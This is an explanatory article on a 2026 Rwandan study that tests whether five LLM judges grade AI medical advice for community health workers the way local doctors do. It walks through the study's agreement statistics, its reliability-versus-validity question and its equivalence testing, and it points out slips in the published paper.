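# The 2026 Rwandan study of AI judges for clinical AI answers

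## The health workers' questions, the clinicians and the AI judges

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether large language models can grade medical advice the way Rwandan doctors do. The best of the five models matched the doctors on only 4 of 11 criteria, and all five missed demographic bias that the doctors saw in some of the advice. The models gave similar scores when they repeated the grading, and even the most expensive model cost about 75 times less than the doctors.

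A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write by processing a vast amount of text, and it can answer questions, translate or give advice. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Health services in places with few doctors are interested in these models because a health worker with a phone could ask one for help at any hour. But bad medical advice can hurt people, so somebody has to check the answers before a model is introduced and for as long as it is used.

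The established way to check the answers is to have experienced clinicians read and mark them. Williams and colleagues see two problems with this. First, clinicians' time is expensive and the checking never ends, because the same model can give a sound answer to a question today and an unsafe one tomorrow. Second, clinicians disagree, even when they trained in the same health system, and it is not obvious whose mark should count.

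An LLM judge, a large language model told to score another system's answer against written criteria, might ease both problems. The criteria form a scoring rubric, which lists the qualities that matter and describes the kind of answer that earns each mark. For clear communication, for example, a confusing answer full of jargon gets 1 out of 5 and an exceptionally clear and concise one gets 5. The judge receives the question, the answer and the rubric as text and returns scores. These scores won't necessarily match a doctor's, and a health service would want to know whether they do before relying on them.

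The judging study has four authors, who work at PATH, a global health non-profit; Digital Umuganda, a technology company in Kigali; and the University of Birmingham. They chose Rwanda for a medical reason and also because three of them had just helped to build a large collection of health workers' questions there, with answers from models and local clinicians. Doctors had already marked a sample of the collection.

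### Community health workers and their questions

In a Rwandan village, the first person a sick patient sees is often a community health worker, a local person with limited training. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025), the plan for a separate study of real consultations, describes how these workers sort urgent cases from minor ones, treat a limited number of common conditions and refer other patients. They focus mostly on mothers, children and infectious disease. They take targeted courses and follow a national decision algorithm, a fixed tree of questions that leads to a treatment or a referral. Some use it on paper, and by December 2024 about 1,500 workers had it in a smartphone app.

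A fixed decision tree works for common illnesses, but Menon and colleagues point out that it may fail patients with unusual symptoms or conditions it doesn't cover. A language model might help there, since the health worker could describe the case in ordinary speech and ask about whatever the tree leaves out.

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, by Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, examines how good such support would be. It appeared in Nature Health in February 2026, five months before the judging study. It presents a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models with one another or with people.

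The questions came from 101 of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers. They worked in four districts: Gicumbi and Gakenke in the north, Nyanza in the south and Ngoma in the east. According to PATH's *Designing Trust*, a 2025 guide to building datasets of this kind, the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which runs the national health programmes, proposed both the districts and the workers, picking districts where it had already handed out smartphones and looking for workers with experience in the role. The group was probably a little better equipped than the average community health worker.

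In December 2024 the workers attended one-day workshops, where trainers taught them to describe a case in the order nurses commonly use when handing over a patient. The workers describe how the patient presented, add the relevant history, say what they think is wrong, and then report what they did and what they would like to ask. Over the following three weeks they spoke their questions into a phone app in Kinyarwanda, the national language. The researchers hoped for at least 60 questions from each worker and received 7,143 in all.

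Six nurses listened to every recording. They rejected 1,534, about a fifth, because the audio was incomplete or inaudible, the worker had not followed the format, or there was too little information for any clinician to give good advice. That left 5,609 accepted questions. The largest category was "other", with 1,613 questions. Another 1,133 were about malaria, 802 about the health of mothers and newborns, 72 about gender-based violence and 56 about epidemics.

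These questions are tidier than the ones a live service would receive. The workers wrote them after training, based on typical cases, and the nurses then removed the worst fifth. Williams and colleagues describe them as simulated requests for help. An LLM judge working with these questions never receives a garbled or half-finished one.

Software transcribed the recordings and translated the transcripts into English. Eight linguists corrected both, checking the audio when necessary. They left only 586 of the first translation program's 2,784 translations unchanged. The researchers then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the linguists accepted 2,711 of the remaining translations unchanged.

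Twenty clinicians wrote the human answers. Fourteen were general practitioners with two to five years of clinical experience, and six were senior nurses with at least five. For each question, a clinician listened to the recording, restated the question in their own words, and then typed or dictated the reply a health worker might hope to get from a telephone advice service, if one existed. The clinicians answered 5,422 questions, exceeding their target of 5,000.

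Five language models answered the same 5,422 questions: Gemini-2-Flash from Google, GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Meditron-70B, an openly available medical model. Four of them wrote separate answers in English and Kinyarwanda. Meditron could not write usable Kinyarwanda, so only its English answers were included. The clinicians each wrote in the language they preferred, and GPT-4o translated their answers into the other. Some of the clinicians' English answers were therefore machine translations, which could have put them at a disadvantage against models that wrote directly in English. However, Rutunda and colleagues found no significant difference in score between clinicians who wrote in English and those who wrote in Kinyarwanda.

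### One question and two answers

Rutunda and colleagues give an example from the collection, a question about a 52-year-old woman who weighed 38 kilograms. She had begun to speak loudly during a discussion commemorating the 1994 genocide against the Tutsi. The health worker had taken her to a quiet place, could see that she was suffering from trauma, and asked what else to do for her.

The clinician answers in a few lines that if the worker cannot calm the woman, she may have post-traumatic stress disorder, and that people with this disorder often also have depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder. The clinician concludes that she needs a psychiatrist, who can treat her with drugs and psychotherapy.

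Gemini-2's answer is a page long and has several headings. It opens with thanks in Kinyarwanda, then lists things the worker can do at once: offer the woman water and somewhere comfortable to sit, ask her to name five things she can see and four she can touch, and breathe slowly with her. It advises listening without pressing her and avoiding questions about the genocide itself. It notes that her low weight may be a sign of malnutrition and suggests checking whether she has enough to eat. It lists places to refer her, from the health centre to local counselling groups, and adds that the Gacaca courts, community courts held after the genocide, may have caused some people further trauma. It ends with a brief note on the worker's own wellbeing and a question about which services exist nearby.

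The clinician's answer is brief and names a likely diagnosis and a specialist. But it doesn't mention the woman's weight or tell the worker what to do until a psychiatrist is available, which may take a while in a village. Gemini-2's answer covers those gaps, but it is long for someone with a distressed patient in front of her, and it is fair to question whether the history of the Gacaca courts helps at that moment. Much of the score will depend on how a rater weighs completeness against brevity.

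In the benchmark, the raters favored more complete answers. On the English questions, Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 across all criteria, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron 3.99. Across both languages, Gemini-2 scored on average 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners, with leads of 0.38 to 1.10 on individual criteria. All five models outscored the local clinicians. The models' scores fell by about 0.15 points when they wrote in Kinyarwanda but remained above the clinicians' scores.

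The clinicians' weakness was leaving out important material. General practitioners averaged 3.38 for including it and 4.02 for keeping out irrelevant material, while nurses averaged 3.28 and 3.99. Rutunda and colleagues think the raters favoured the models' structured and comprehensive replies over the clinicians' shorter ones. The clinicians' scores were also less even across topics. General practitioners fell to 3.42 on family planning, whereas Gemini-2 averaged at least 4.32 on every topic.

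These results don't show that patients would fare better with a model's help. The raters scored single answers on a screen, with no follow-up questions, and nobody tested whether health workers would act on the advice. More important for the judging study, the best models' answers scored close to the top of the scale, so an AI judge that gives fives freely will often come close to the doctors' scores even if it is poor at assessing answers.

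### How the doctors scored the answers

The judging study uses the doctors' marks from the benchmark. Williams and colleagues added LLM judges, which marked the same answers.

For the marking, the researchers drew 524 questions at random from the 5,422. The doctors read 416 of these in English, answers included, and the other 108 in Kinyarwanda. An English question came with six answers, five from models and one from a clinician. A Kinyarwanda question came with five, because Meditron had none to offer. That makes about 3,000 answers, and since each one needs 11 scores, every LLM judge had to produce more than 30,000 of them. (The two papers often write "question–answer pair" where they mean a question with its whole set of answers, which can make the sample look a sixth of its real size.)

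Six doctors from Butaro District Hospital, none of whom had written any of the answers, served as clinician raters. All were general practitioners who knew both languages; four had three years of clinical experience, one had four and one had five. The hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre selected them to represent the clinical judgement that patients meet in frontline care. Rutunda and colleagues call them senior doctors, but they had about as much experience as the general practitioners whose answers they marked, who had two to five years.

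The researchers divided the six doctors into two groups of three and gave each group 262 questions, half of the total. In each group, two doctors scored and the third supervised.

1. Each scorer read all the answers to a question and marked every one of them from 1 to 5 on the 11 criteria, without consulting the other.
2. The two compared their marks. A difference of one point could stand. If they were two or more points apart on any criterion, they discussed it, with the supervisor leading the conversation.
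3. They adjusted their marks until no gap exceeded one point.
4. If they could not agree, the researchers removed the question from the data.

If one doctor gave an answer 5 for logical reasoning and the other gave it 3, they had to discuss the difference. If the second doctor gave it 4, both scores went into the data unchanged. Each answer therefore has two similar scores for each criterion rather than a single agreed one.

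The clinicians could not agree on 18 questions, 15 in English and 3 in Kinyarwanda, and the study removed them, leaving 506. PATH's guide recommends that a third, usually more senior clinician read such cases alone and give a deciding score. The Rwandan supervisors led a discussion instead. The removed questions may well have been interesting, since doctors could not agree on them even after talking, but they made up only about 3% of the original 524 and can hardly have changed the averages.

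The discussions could have moved them much more. Under the rule, no two surviving marks for the same answer can be two points apart, so the doctors appear to agree more than they would have if each had worked alone. How much more is unknown, because the researchers kept no record of the marks before discussion. Williams and colleagues defend the method by arguing that expert panels also write clinical guidelines by deliberation. They say explicitly that they are comparing the models with this consensus, not with the full range of medical opinion.

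PATH describes a procedure that hides the source of each answer from the expert raters. However, an attentive rater could probably guess the source when two answers differ as much as those about the woman at the commemoration.

### The 11 criteria

The Rwandan team adapted its rubric from one that Google's researchers used to evaluate Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model. It did this with experts from Digital Umuganda, the Rwanda Biomedical Centre and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, the government's innovation lab. Two criteria in particular, understanding of local context and potential for demographic bias, came out of that consultation. An appendix to PATH's guide gives an example rubric with the same 11 criteria and a description of each mark from 1 to 5. The last two columns below paraphrase the descriptions of marks 1 and 5.

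| Criterion | What the rater decides | An answer that earns 1 | An answer that earns 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with medical consensus | Does the advice fit guidelines, evidence and expert opinion? | Contradicts the guidelines | Fits current guidelines fully |
| Question comprehension | Does the answer deal with what the health worker asked? | Misreads the question | Covers every part, including worries the worker only hinted at |
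| Knowledge recall | Are the medical facts correct and relevant? | Contains wrong or misleading facts | Has the accuracy and range of an expert |
| Logical reasoning | Do the conclusions follow? | Jumps about and ends in wrong conclusions | Reasons clearly, step by step |
| Inclusion of irrelevant content | Does unnecessary material distract the reader? | Has so much of it that the answer loses its use | Has none |
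| Omission of important information | Is anything critical missing? | Lacks details that safety or quality depends on | Lacks nothing critical |
| Possible extent of harm | How bad could the harm be if the worker followed the advice? | Could cost a life or do severe harm | Is entirely safe |
| Possible likelihood of harm | How probable is harm if the worker followed the advice? | Very probably does harm | Very probably does none |
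| Clear communication | Is the answer clear, professional and right for its reader? | Confuses the reader | Is exceptionally clear and concise |
| Understanding of local context | Does the advice suit the region, its culture and its resources? | Ignores them | Is practical and culturally fitting |
| Potential for demographic bias | Does the answer treat people fairly whatever their age, gender, race, ethnicity or social and economic status? | Shows bias that could harm or disadvantage someone | Shows none, and attends to the needs of particular groups |

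A score of 5 is the best on every criterion, though the names of several criteria make this unclear. For possible extent of harm, a 5 means the answer is safe, and for potential for demographic bias, it means the answer is fair. When an LLM judge gives every answer a 5 for potential for demographic bias, it has found no bias in any of them.

Some of the criteria overlap. An answer with a wrong dose should lose marks for medical consensus, for knowledge and for both kinds of harm, so a single error can count four times. Other criteria conflict. A longer answer can easily score better on omission of important information but worse on inclusion of irrelevant content, as the two answers about the commemoration show. Separate marks let the researchers see where an AI judge treats length differently from a doctor, which one overall grade would hide.

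The criteria also differ in how much outside knowledge they require. A rater can score logical reasoning from little more than the text, but scoring understanding of local context requires knowing what a Rwandan health centre can do and what a village household can afford. The rubric supplies none of that knowledge. The clinicians had it from their daily work, while the AI judges had only what their training text contained.

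### The five judges and their instructions

Williams and colleagues chose five models as LLM judges to cover the main developers and several types of model. Three were commercial systems that customers use over the internet: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Anthropic's Claude-4.1-Opus (sold as Claude Opus 4.1).

The other two, MedGemma and GPT-OSS, are open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own machines. Google made MedGemma by training its general model, Gemma 3, further on medical data. Golden and Pilgrim (2025), in *MedGemma*, present privacy and control as the main attractions of such a model for health care, and they warn developers to validate it for their own purpose before using it. GPT-OSS comes from OpenAI, whose *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) suggests that open models may be especially important in global health, where privacy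 and cost are major concerns. A ministry that wanted to keep its patients' data inside the country would look at open-weight models first.

All five judges worked from the same prompt, the written instruction that a user gives a model. It had these parts:

- the whole rubric, with all 11 criteria;
- four examples of answers with the scores that human raters had given them;
- an explicit instruction not to let an answer's length or its style of wording affect the score;
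- an order to return the 11 scores in a fixed format that a computer can read, with a brief justification.

The researchers wrote the prompt once and did not revise it after seeing results. They based the choice of examples and the warning about length on earlier research. They also did not tune any of the models, which would have meant training them further on doctors' scores to bring the models' scores closer to the doctors'. They wanted to compare the models untuned and to put models and people under similar constraints.

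The clinicians and the AI judges worked under only partly similar constraints. A clinician marked all the answers to one question together and could compare them, while a judge scored each answer separately, returning 11 scores. The clinicians then discussed their scores and revised them, a step the judges did not have. PATH recommends a day of training with at least ten practice cases for human raters; the judges had four examples. Williams and colleagues accept that a fuller prompt, with Rwandan clinical guidelines, facts about local disease and worked examples that explain their scores, might well narrow the gap. Their results describe what a health service would get if it bought access to a model, pasted in the rubric and started scoring answers.

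The results also come from 2025 models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to March of that year, and the MedGemma models came out in May and July. OpenAI published GPT-OSS on 5 August. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) announced the model that was the best judge the same day, and GPT-5 followed two days later. The study's preprint, also titled *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, already has Claude in front with 4 of 11 criteria, so the July 2026 journal version is not a fresh test on newer models.

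Models change a lot in a year, so the study's scores should not be taken to describe the models on sale at the end of 2026. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models on Epoch AI's general index of capability when it came out and has since dropped to 71st of 242, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 6th of 133 to 97th of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1*. The index covers things like mathematics and programming, and a higher place on it does not make a model a better judge of advice to a Rwandan health worker. GPT-5 ranked well above Claude on the index but matched the doctors on fewer criteria.

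### Slips in the published paper

Williams and colleagues name two of their judges "MedGemma-20B" and "GPT-OSS-70B", but neither version exists. The number roughly indicates a model's size, in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Golden and Pilgrim list MedGemma in sizes of 4 and 27 billion, so the study more likely used the larger one. OpenAI released GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion, and 70 is halfway between, so there is no way to guess which of those the study used.

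On HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of health conversations, the larger version of GPT-OSS scored 57.6% and the smaller one 42.5%, each at its highest reasoning setting. On a general knowledge test in Swahili, they scored 72.3% and 60.7%. OpenAI did not report a result for Kinyarwanda, but the gap in Swahili, another East African language, suggests that the choice of version could matter for the 108 Kinyarwanda questions. A health service that wanted to repeat the work with GPT-OSS would not know which version to download. The researchers also write in their discussion of limitations that they left out open-source models, although anyone can download both GPT-OSS and MedGemma.

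The question counts are also inconsistent. The sample is 524 questions in most places and 542 in two others, which looks like a transposed digit. The doctors marked 416 questions in English, but the researchers report fitting their statistical model to 412 English answers and 108 Kinyarwanda ones, where "answers" must again mean questions with their sets of answers. Removing the 18 deadlocked questions doesn't explain either number, since it should leave 401 questions in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda, the 506 that Rutunda and colleagues report. Differences of this size would barely change an average over thousands of scores, but they leave some doubt about exactly which questions were analysed.

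## Consistency: how far the raters agreed with one another

Consistency is how closely raters agree with one another, or with themselves when they repeat the work. Williams and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges were more consistent than the doctors, which is true when raters are compared two at a time. When each group is measured as a whole, the doctors were slightly more consistent, but they had also discussed their scores before the scores were recorded.

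### Three measures of agreement

The Rwandan study used three measures of agreement, but not the simplest one, which is the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, find that measure flawed in nearly every respect. Its main fault is that nobody can tell what a given percentage means. For example, two raters who give mostly fives will match most of the time even if neither has read the answers.

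Quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa compares two raters. For each answer, one takes the gap between their two scores and squares it, so that a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The average of these squares is the observed disagreement. One then compares every score from the first rater with every score from the second, whichever answers they belong to. The average squared gap across all those combinations is the disagreement to expect by chance. The formula is:

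kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means identical scores, and 0 means that the raters agree no better than chance. Suppose two doctors score five answers for clear communication. The first gives 5, 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the second gives 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3. The squared gaps between their scores are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. Pairing each of the first doctor's scores with each of the second's gives 25 pairs, whose squared gaps average 2. Kappa is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 2, or 0.8.

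Kendall's tau-b uses only the order in which two raters rank the answers. It compares which answer each rater prefers in every possible pair. Pairs they order the same way raise tau-b, pairs they order in opposite ways lower it, and the formula adjusts for ties. The five answers above make ten pairs. The doctors order seven of them the same way and none in opposite ways, and in the other three, one of the doctors has a tie. Tau-b is about 0.82, close to kappa.

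The two measures give different results when one rater is stricter than the other. If a third doctor scored every answer one point below the first, tau-b between those two would be a perfect 1, because both would rank the answers in the same order, but kappa would be only 0.68.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which has the same form as kappa. Alpha works with any number of raters and allows for missing scores, which was necessary in the Rwandan study because each group of doctors marked only half of the questions. Alpha calculates the disagreement expected by chance from all the raters' scores pooled together, whereas kappa uses each rater's own distribution of scores. Hayes and Krippendorff object that, with kappa's method, consistent disagreement between a strict rater and a generous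 one can inflate kappa.

### Agreement between pairs of raters

Williams and colleagues calculated kappa and tau-b for pairs of raters and averaged them by type of pair. The standard deviation, in brackets, shows how much the values varied among pairs of the same type.

| Raters compared | Mean kappa | Mean tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| A model with itself on a repeat run | 0.90 (0.04) | 0.85 (0.06) |
| Two different models | 0.53 (0.14) | 0.51 (0.09) |
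| Two clinicians | 0.32 (0.21) | 0.37 (0.18) |
| A model and a clinician | 0.22 (0.08) | 0.24 (0.06) |

Pairs of models agreed more closely than pairs of clinicians did, and pairs of one model and one clinician agreed least. The four types of pair ranked in the same order on both measures.

The figure of 0.90 means that a model's scores barely changed from one run to the next. It is unclear how many models the figure covers, because the results section describes three runs for every model, while the methods section mentions repeating only the best-performing one. The study has no matching figure for the doctors, because nobody asked them to score the same answers twice.

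The clinicians' 0.32 is the least reliable number in the table because it comes from so few pairs of raters. The five models form ten pairs, all of which scored the same answers. The two groups of doctors marked different questions, so at most six pairs of doctors can have scored any of the same answers, and only two if the supervisors never scored. The large standard deviation is consistent with this. Some pairs of doctors must have agreed about as well as two models did, and others hardly at all.

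Kappa was only 0.32 even though no two doctors' scores for the same answer were more than a point apart. Most of the scores were high, and kappa drops when nearly everything gets a similar score, because chance alone would then produce small gaps too. *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* has an extreme case. Two graders scored a model's recommendations for 100 patients, and between 91% and 99% of their scores, depending on the criterion, were within one point of each other, yet weighted kappa ranged from −0.06 to 0.19. The low kappa in Rwanda means that the small differences between the doctors' scores were large compared with the differences between the answers.

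### Agreement across each whole group

On alpha, the order of the two groups is reversed, with the clinicians at 0.55 and the models at 0.50. Alpha for all the raters together was 0.37, lower than for either group alone, as expected when models and clinicians agree so little with each other. None of these values is high. Hayes and Krippendorff call an alpha of 0.76 modest in an example where five people rate the tone of 40 newspaper articles.

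Williams and colleagues attribute the models' lower alpha to a few models that scored differently from the rest. Gemini scored most criteria higher than the clinicians did and GPT-5 scored most of them lower, which widened the spread of the group's scores. When the researchers left Gemini out, alpha for the remaining four models rose by 0.04 and could no longer be distinguished from the clinicians' alpha. If a health service used several models, their consistency would therefore depend on which ones it picked.

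But Gemini explains only part of the reversal. The models have nearly the same figure on both measures, 0.53 for kappa and 0.50 for alpha, while the clinicians' figure rises from 0.32 for kappa to 0.55 for alpha. Williams and colleagues don't discuss this jump, but there are at least two possible reasons for it. First, kappa is averaged over pairs, so a pair of doctors with few answers in common counts as much as a pair with many, whereas alpha pools all the scores. Second, the two groups of doctors marked different answers, so alpha can't separate a difference in strictness from a difference in the answers themselves. If one group was harsher, its answers would look worse, and the wider spread of scores would raise alpha. The models all scored every answer, so any difference in strictness between them lowers their alpha.

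The margins of error are narrow, 0.54 to 0.56 for the clinicians and 0.49 to 0.51 for the models. The researchers calculated them by resampling the answers, so they show only how much the figures would change if the same raters scored different answers. With six other doctors or five other models, the 0.05 difference between the two groups could easily disappear or double.

### The effect of the doctors' discussions

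The researchers kept only the scores from after the doctors' discussions. This matters most for consistency, because measures like kappa and alpha assume that raters work alone. Hayes and Krippendorff make independent rating a condition for any reliability measure. Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, had five people classify 21 papers on nature conservation and then discuss their differences. They did not use kappa or alpha because the discussion would break that assumption.

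Other studies of AI medical answers show that discussion between raters can hide how much they first disagreed. In *Assessing Readability and DISCERN Quality of Osteoporosis Education Materials*, three specialists scored texts written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They differed on 14 of 192 item scores before they talked and on none afterwards, so agreement measured only after the discussion would have been perfect. The lung cancer study also had its two graders score the recommendations of a human team of specialists. One grader gave an average score of 4.26 and the other 3.30, and a consensus process then settled the difference. Gemini and GPT-5 differ in strictness in the same way, but their scoring included no consensus process.

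In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, three people rated advice for patients after back surgery. Agreement between single raters, measured by the intraclass correlation (where 1 again means perfect agreement), ranged from 0.15 for relevance to 0.52 for overall quality, and was 0.25 for patient safety. Without the discussions in Rwanda, the models' lead on kappa would probably have been larger, and the clinicians' small lead on alpha might have disappeared. So the claim that the models are more consistent than doctors is probably right for doctors who work alone.

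*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* reports the raters' agreement across all 324 pairs of scores given before they reached a consensus. It uses the consensus scores for everything else.

Beher and colleagues found that most disagreements among their raters came from mistakes, such as overlooking something in the text, and that discussion resolved most of them. A doctor who missed a wrong dose on first reading could correct the score once a colleague pointed it out. The scores given after discussion are therefore probably a better standard for judging the models, even though they are a poor guide to how consistent doctors are.

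### Whether consistent judges can be trusted

It is tempting to conclude from these figures that the models are good judges. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A model gives an answer nearly the same scores every time.
2. Different models give the same answer similar scores.
3. If scores come out much the same on every run and from different models, they reflect how good the answer is.
4. So the models' scores reflect how good the answers are, and a health service can rely on them.

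The study supports the first premise well, with a kappa of 0.90, and the second only moderately, with a kappa of 0.53. The third premise confuses reliability with validity, so the argument fails there. Scores are reliable if rating the same answers again, with the same rater or another, gives the same scores. They are valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure, in this case the quality of the advice. Reliability can be calculated from the scores alone, but assessing validity requires some knowledge of what the right scores would have been.

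A single rater can repeat the same error on every run. Suppose a model's training text led it to treat lab tests as available everywhere. It would consistently give a high score for understanding of local context to an answer that tells a village health worker to order a lab test. Kappa between the runs could be a perfect 1 while all those scores were wrong. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, cite a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that were only weakly related to those of human raters.

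Adding more judges helps only if they make different errors. DeShong and colleagues warn that LLM judges can agree with one another and still be inaccurate because they share a bias. This is a realistic concern, since the large developers train their models on much of the same public text. It also fits the Rwandan results, where two models agreed far better with each other (0.53) than a model did with a clinician (0.22). The models must have something in common that the doctors lack. That could be a shared blind spot, and it looks like one on demographic bias, where nearly all the models gave nearly every answer full marks. The models may also have noticed things the doctors missed. The agreement figures alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

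Doctors can also share errors. All six worked at the same hospital, and discussion can spread a mistake as well as correct it, especially if one person dominates. Beher and colleagues point out that when raters agree on a wrong classification, reliability rises while validity falls, and in the worst case people trust data they shouldn't.

Consistency is still useful for ruling judges out, because a judge whose scores change at random from one run to the next can't be valid. DeShong and colleagues used it this way when they were building an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They had five LLM judges score the coach's feedback, with no expert scores for comparison, and kept a judge for the next stage only if it agreed with two leading commercial models about as well as those two agreed with each other. This saves experts from spending time on unsuitable judges, but DeShong and colleagues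 are clear that it doesn't show the remaining judges are accurate. Disagreement was also useful, because one judge reported invented facts in the coach's feedback where no other judge found any, so the researchers knew where to look.

A consistent judge can also compare two versions of one system, even if its scores are wrong. Suppose doctors would give the old version of an advice service an average of 4.2 and the new one 4.5. A judge that always scores half a point too low would give them 3.7 and 4.0. The difference is still 0.3, because both averages are off by the same amount. That may be enough for a team that changes its system every week and wants to know whether the advice is getting better or worse.

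This works only if the judge's error is the same for both versions. If the new version writes longer answers and the judge favours length, the new version will seem better than it is. A judge that already gives the old version full marks can't score the new one any higher. DeShong and colleagues ran into a related problem when they compared two models as the basis for their coach. One model led in 29 of 35 comparisons, across five judges and seven criteria, but its lead wasn't clear enough to meet their standard on any criterion. Part of the lead arose because some of the other model's answers broke off before the end.

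## What it means for a judge to match the clinicians

Two raters can agree about which answers are better and still disagree about how good they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, found that the judges' correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, but some judges were much harsher than others. Neither correlation nor tau-b can measure that difference in harshness.

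Williams and colleagues tested for harshness and leniency directly. For each criterion, they compared the average score a judge would give with the average the doctors would give, and called the judge equivalent if the two were close enough. Claude was equivalent on 4 of 11 criteria, but what that means depends on how the researchers estimated the averages and how close they required them to be.

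### The statistical model

Williams and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the clinicians' using an ordinal model, which relies only on the order of the scores. Subtracting one average from the other would be simpler, but it would treat the step from 1 to 2 as the same size as the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful when a 1 for possible extent of harm can mean a death.

In a model of this kind, each answer has a position on a continuous line of quality. Four cutoffs divide the line into five stretches, one for each score. A rater's impression of an answer varies a little around its position, so an answer near the top cutoff will sometimes get a 4 and sometimes a 5. Each rater also has a shift. A lenient rater's impressions all sit further up the line, so more answers clear the top cutoff. In its basic form, the model is:

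log-odds of a score above k = quality of the answer + shift of the rater − cutoff k

The Rwandan model also has mixed effects, which are extra terms for scores that belong together, such as several scores for one answer. Such terms help distinguish a lenient rater from one who happened to receive good answers.

The model is Bayesian, so it produces a range of possible values for each quantity and a probability for every part of that range. The researchers report the middle value and a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the quantity if the model is right. *Skewed Score* (2025) proposes Bayesian models from the same broad family for comparing automated graders with people, to supplement the usual measures of agreement.

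### How harsh or lenient each judge was

Each judge's overall result is an odds ratio, averaged over the 11 criteria. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio is the judge's odds of giving a higher score divided by the doctors' odds. A ratio of 1 means the judge is as strict as the doctors, below 1 means it is harsher, and above 1 means it is more lenient.

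GPT-5 had an odds ratio of 0.33 (credible interval 0.31 to 0.34), Claude had 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08), and Gemini had 5.81 (5.37 to 6.29). Like Gemini, MedGemma and GPT-OSS were more lenient than the doctors overall, but much less so.

An odds ratio of 5.81 means that Gemini's odds of giving a 5 are 5.81 times a doctor's. It doesn't mean that Gemini gives a 5 almost six times as often, which would be impossible for any answer that doctors already give a 5 most of the time. If a clinician gives a certain kind of answer a 5 with probability 60%, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

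- For GPT-5, the odds are 1.5 × 0.33, or about 0.5. That is a probability of 33%.
- For Gemini, they are 1.5 × 5.81, or about 8.7, a probability of 90%.
- For Claude, they are 1.5 × 0.88, or about 1.3, a probability of 57%.

The model applies the same ratio at every cutoff, so the rest of the scores follow too. Suppose the clinician gives the other 40% of these answers a 4 in 25% of cases, a 3 in 10%, a 2 in 4% and a 1 in 1%. The expected score, the average that the model predicts, is then 4.39. Applying the three odds ratios at each cutoff gives these results:

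| Rater | Probability of a 5 | Expected score | Difference from the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 60% | 4.39 | |
| Claude | 57% | 4.33 | −0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 3.82 | −0.57 |
| Gemini | 90% | 4.86 | +0.47 |

GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answers differ by about a point here. A health ministry that required an average score of 4 from any advice service would reject this one with GPT-5 as the judge and easily approve it with Gemini.

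### Two margins and four verdicts

An ordinary significance test would be a poor way to decide whether a judge matches the doctors. It checks for evidence of a difference, and a small study can find none just because it has too few scores. A study with thousands of scores, like the Rwandan one, will detect differences too small to matter.

Medical researchers faced this problem in drug trials, where they often want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. They first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Anyone who claims the drugs are equivalent must then provide evidence that the true difference is smaller than that margin.

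Williams and colleagues fixed two such margins in advance. The odds ratio had to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. In the example above, where the clinician gives 60% of the answers a 5, a judge inside this margin would give between 55% and 65% of them a 5. On each single criterion, the judge's expected score had to be within 0.20 points of the doctors'. A judge that scored one answer in five a point higher than the doctors did, and matched them on the rest, would be at the edge of that margin.

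There are four possible verdicts. In the last column of the table, the doctors' expected score on a criterion is 4.40, so the margin runs from 4.20 to 4.60.

| Verdict | Rule | A judge whose expected score probably lies between |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | At least 95% of the probability is inside the margin | 4.30 and 4.50 |
| Lenient | At least 95% is above the margin | 4.65 and 4.80 |
| Harsh | At least 95% is below the margin | 3.90 and 4.10 |
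| Inconclusive | None of these applies | 4.50 and 4.70 |

The box that sets out these rules in the published paper has a misprint. It gives the rule for a lenient judge twice and leaves out the rule for a harsh one. The methods section describes the missing rule correctly.

### Why Claude failed overall

Claude's odds ratio of 0.88 is inside the margin, but its credible interval of 0.71 to 1.08 extends below the margin's lower limit of 0.80. Claude might be as strict as the doctors, or it might be noticeably harsher. If the probability follows a rough bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Claude's true ratio is inside the margin is about 80%, below the 95% the rule requires.

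So the overall result for Claude is inconclusive. Williams and colleagues correctly write that Claude failed to meet their conditions for equivalence, but a reader could easily take this to mean they had shown that it differed from the doctors. They had shown a difference only for the other four judges.

Claude's wide interval also made it harder to pass. On a logarithmic scale, where a ratio of 0.80 is as far from 1 as a ratio of 1.25, the interval is about 94% as wide as the margin. With that much uncertainty, even a judge exactly as strict as the doctors would barely have passed. It isn't obvious why Claude's interval was over four times as wide as GPT-5's on this scale, since both judges scored the same answers.

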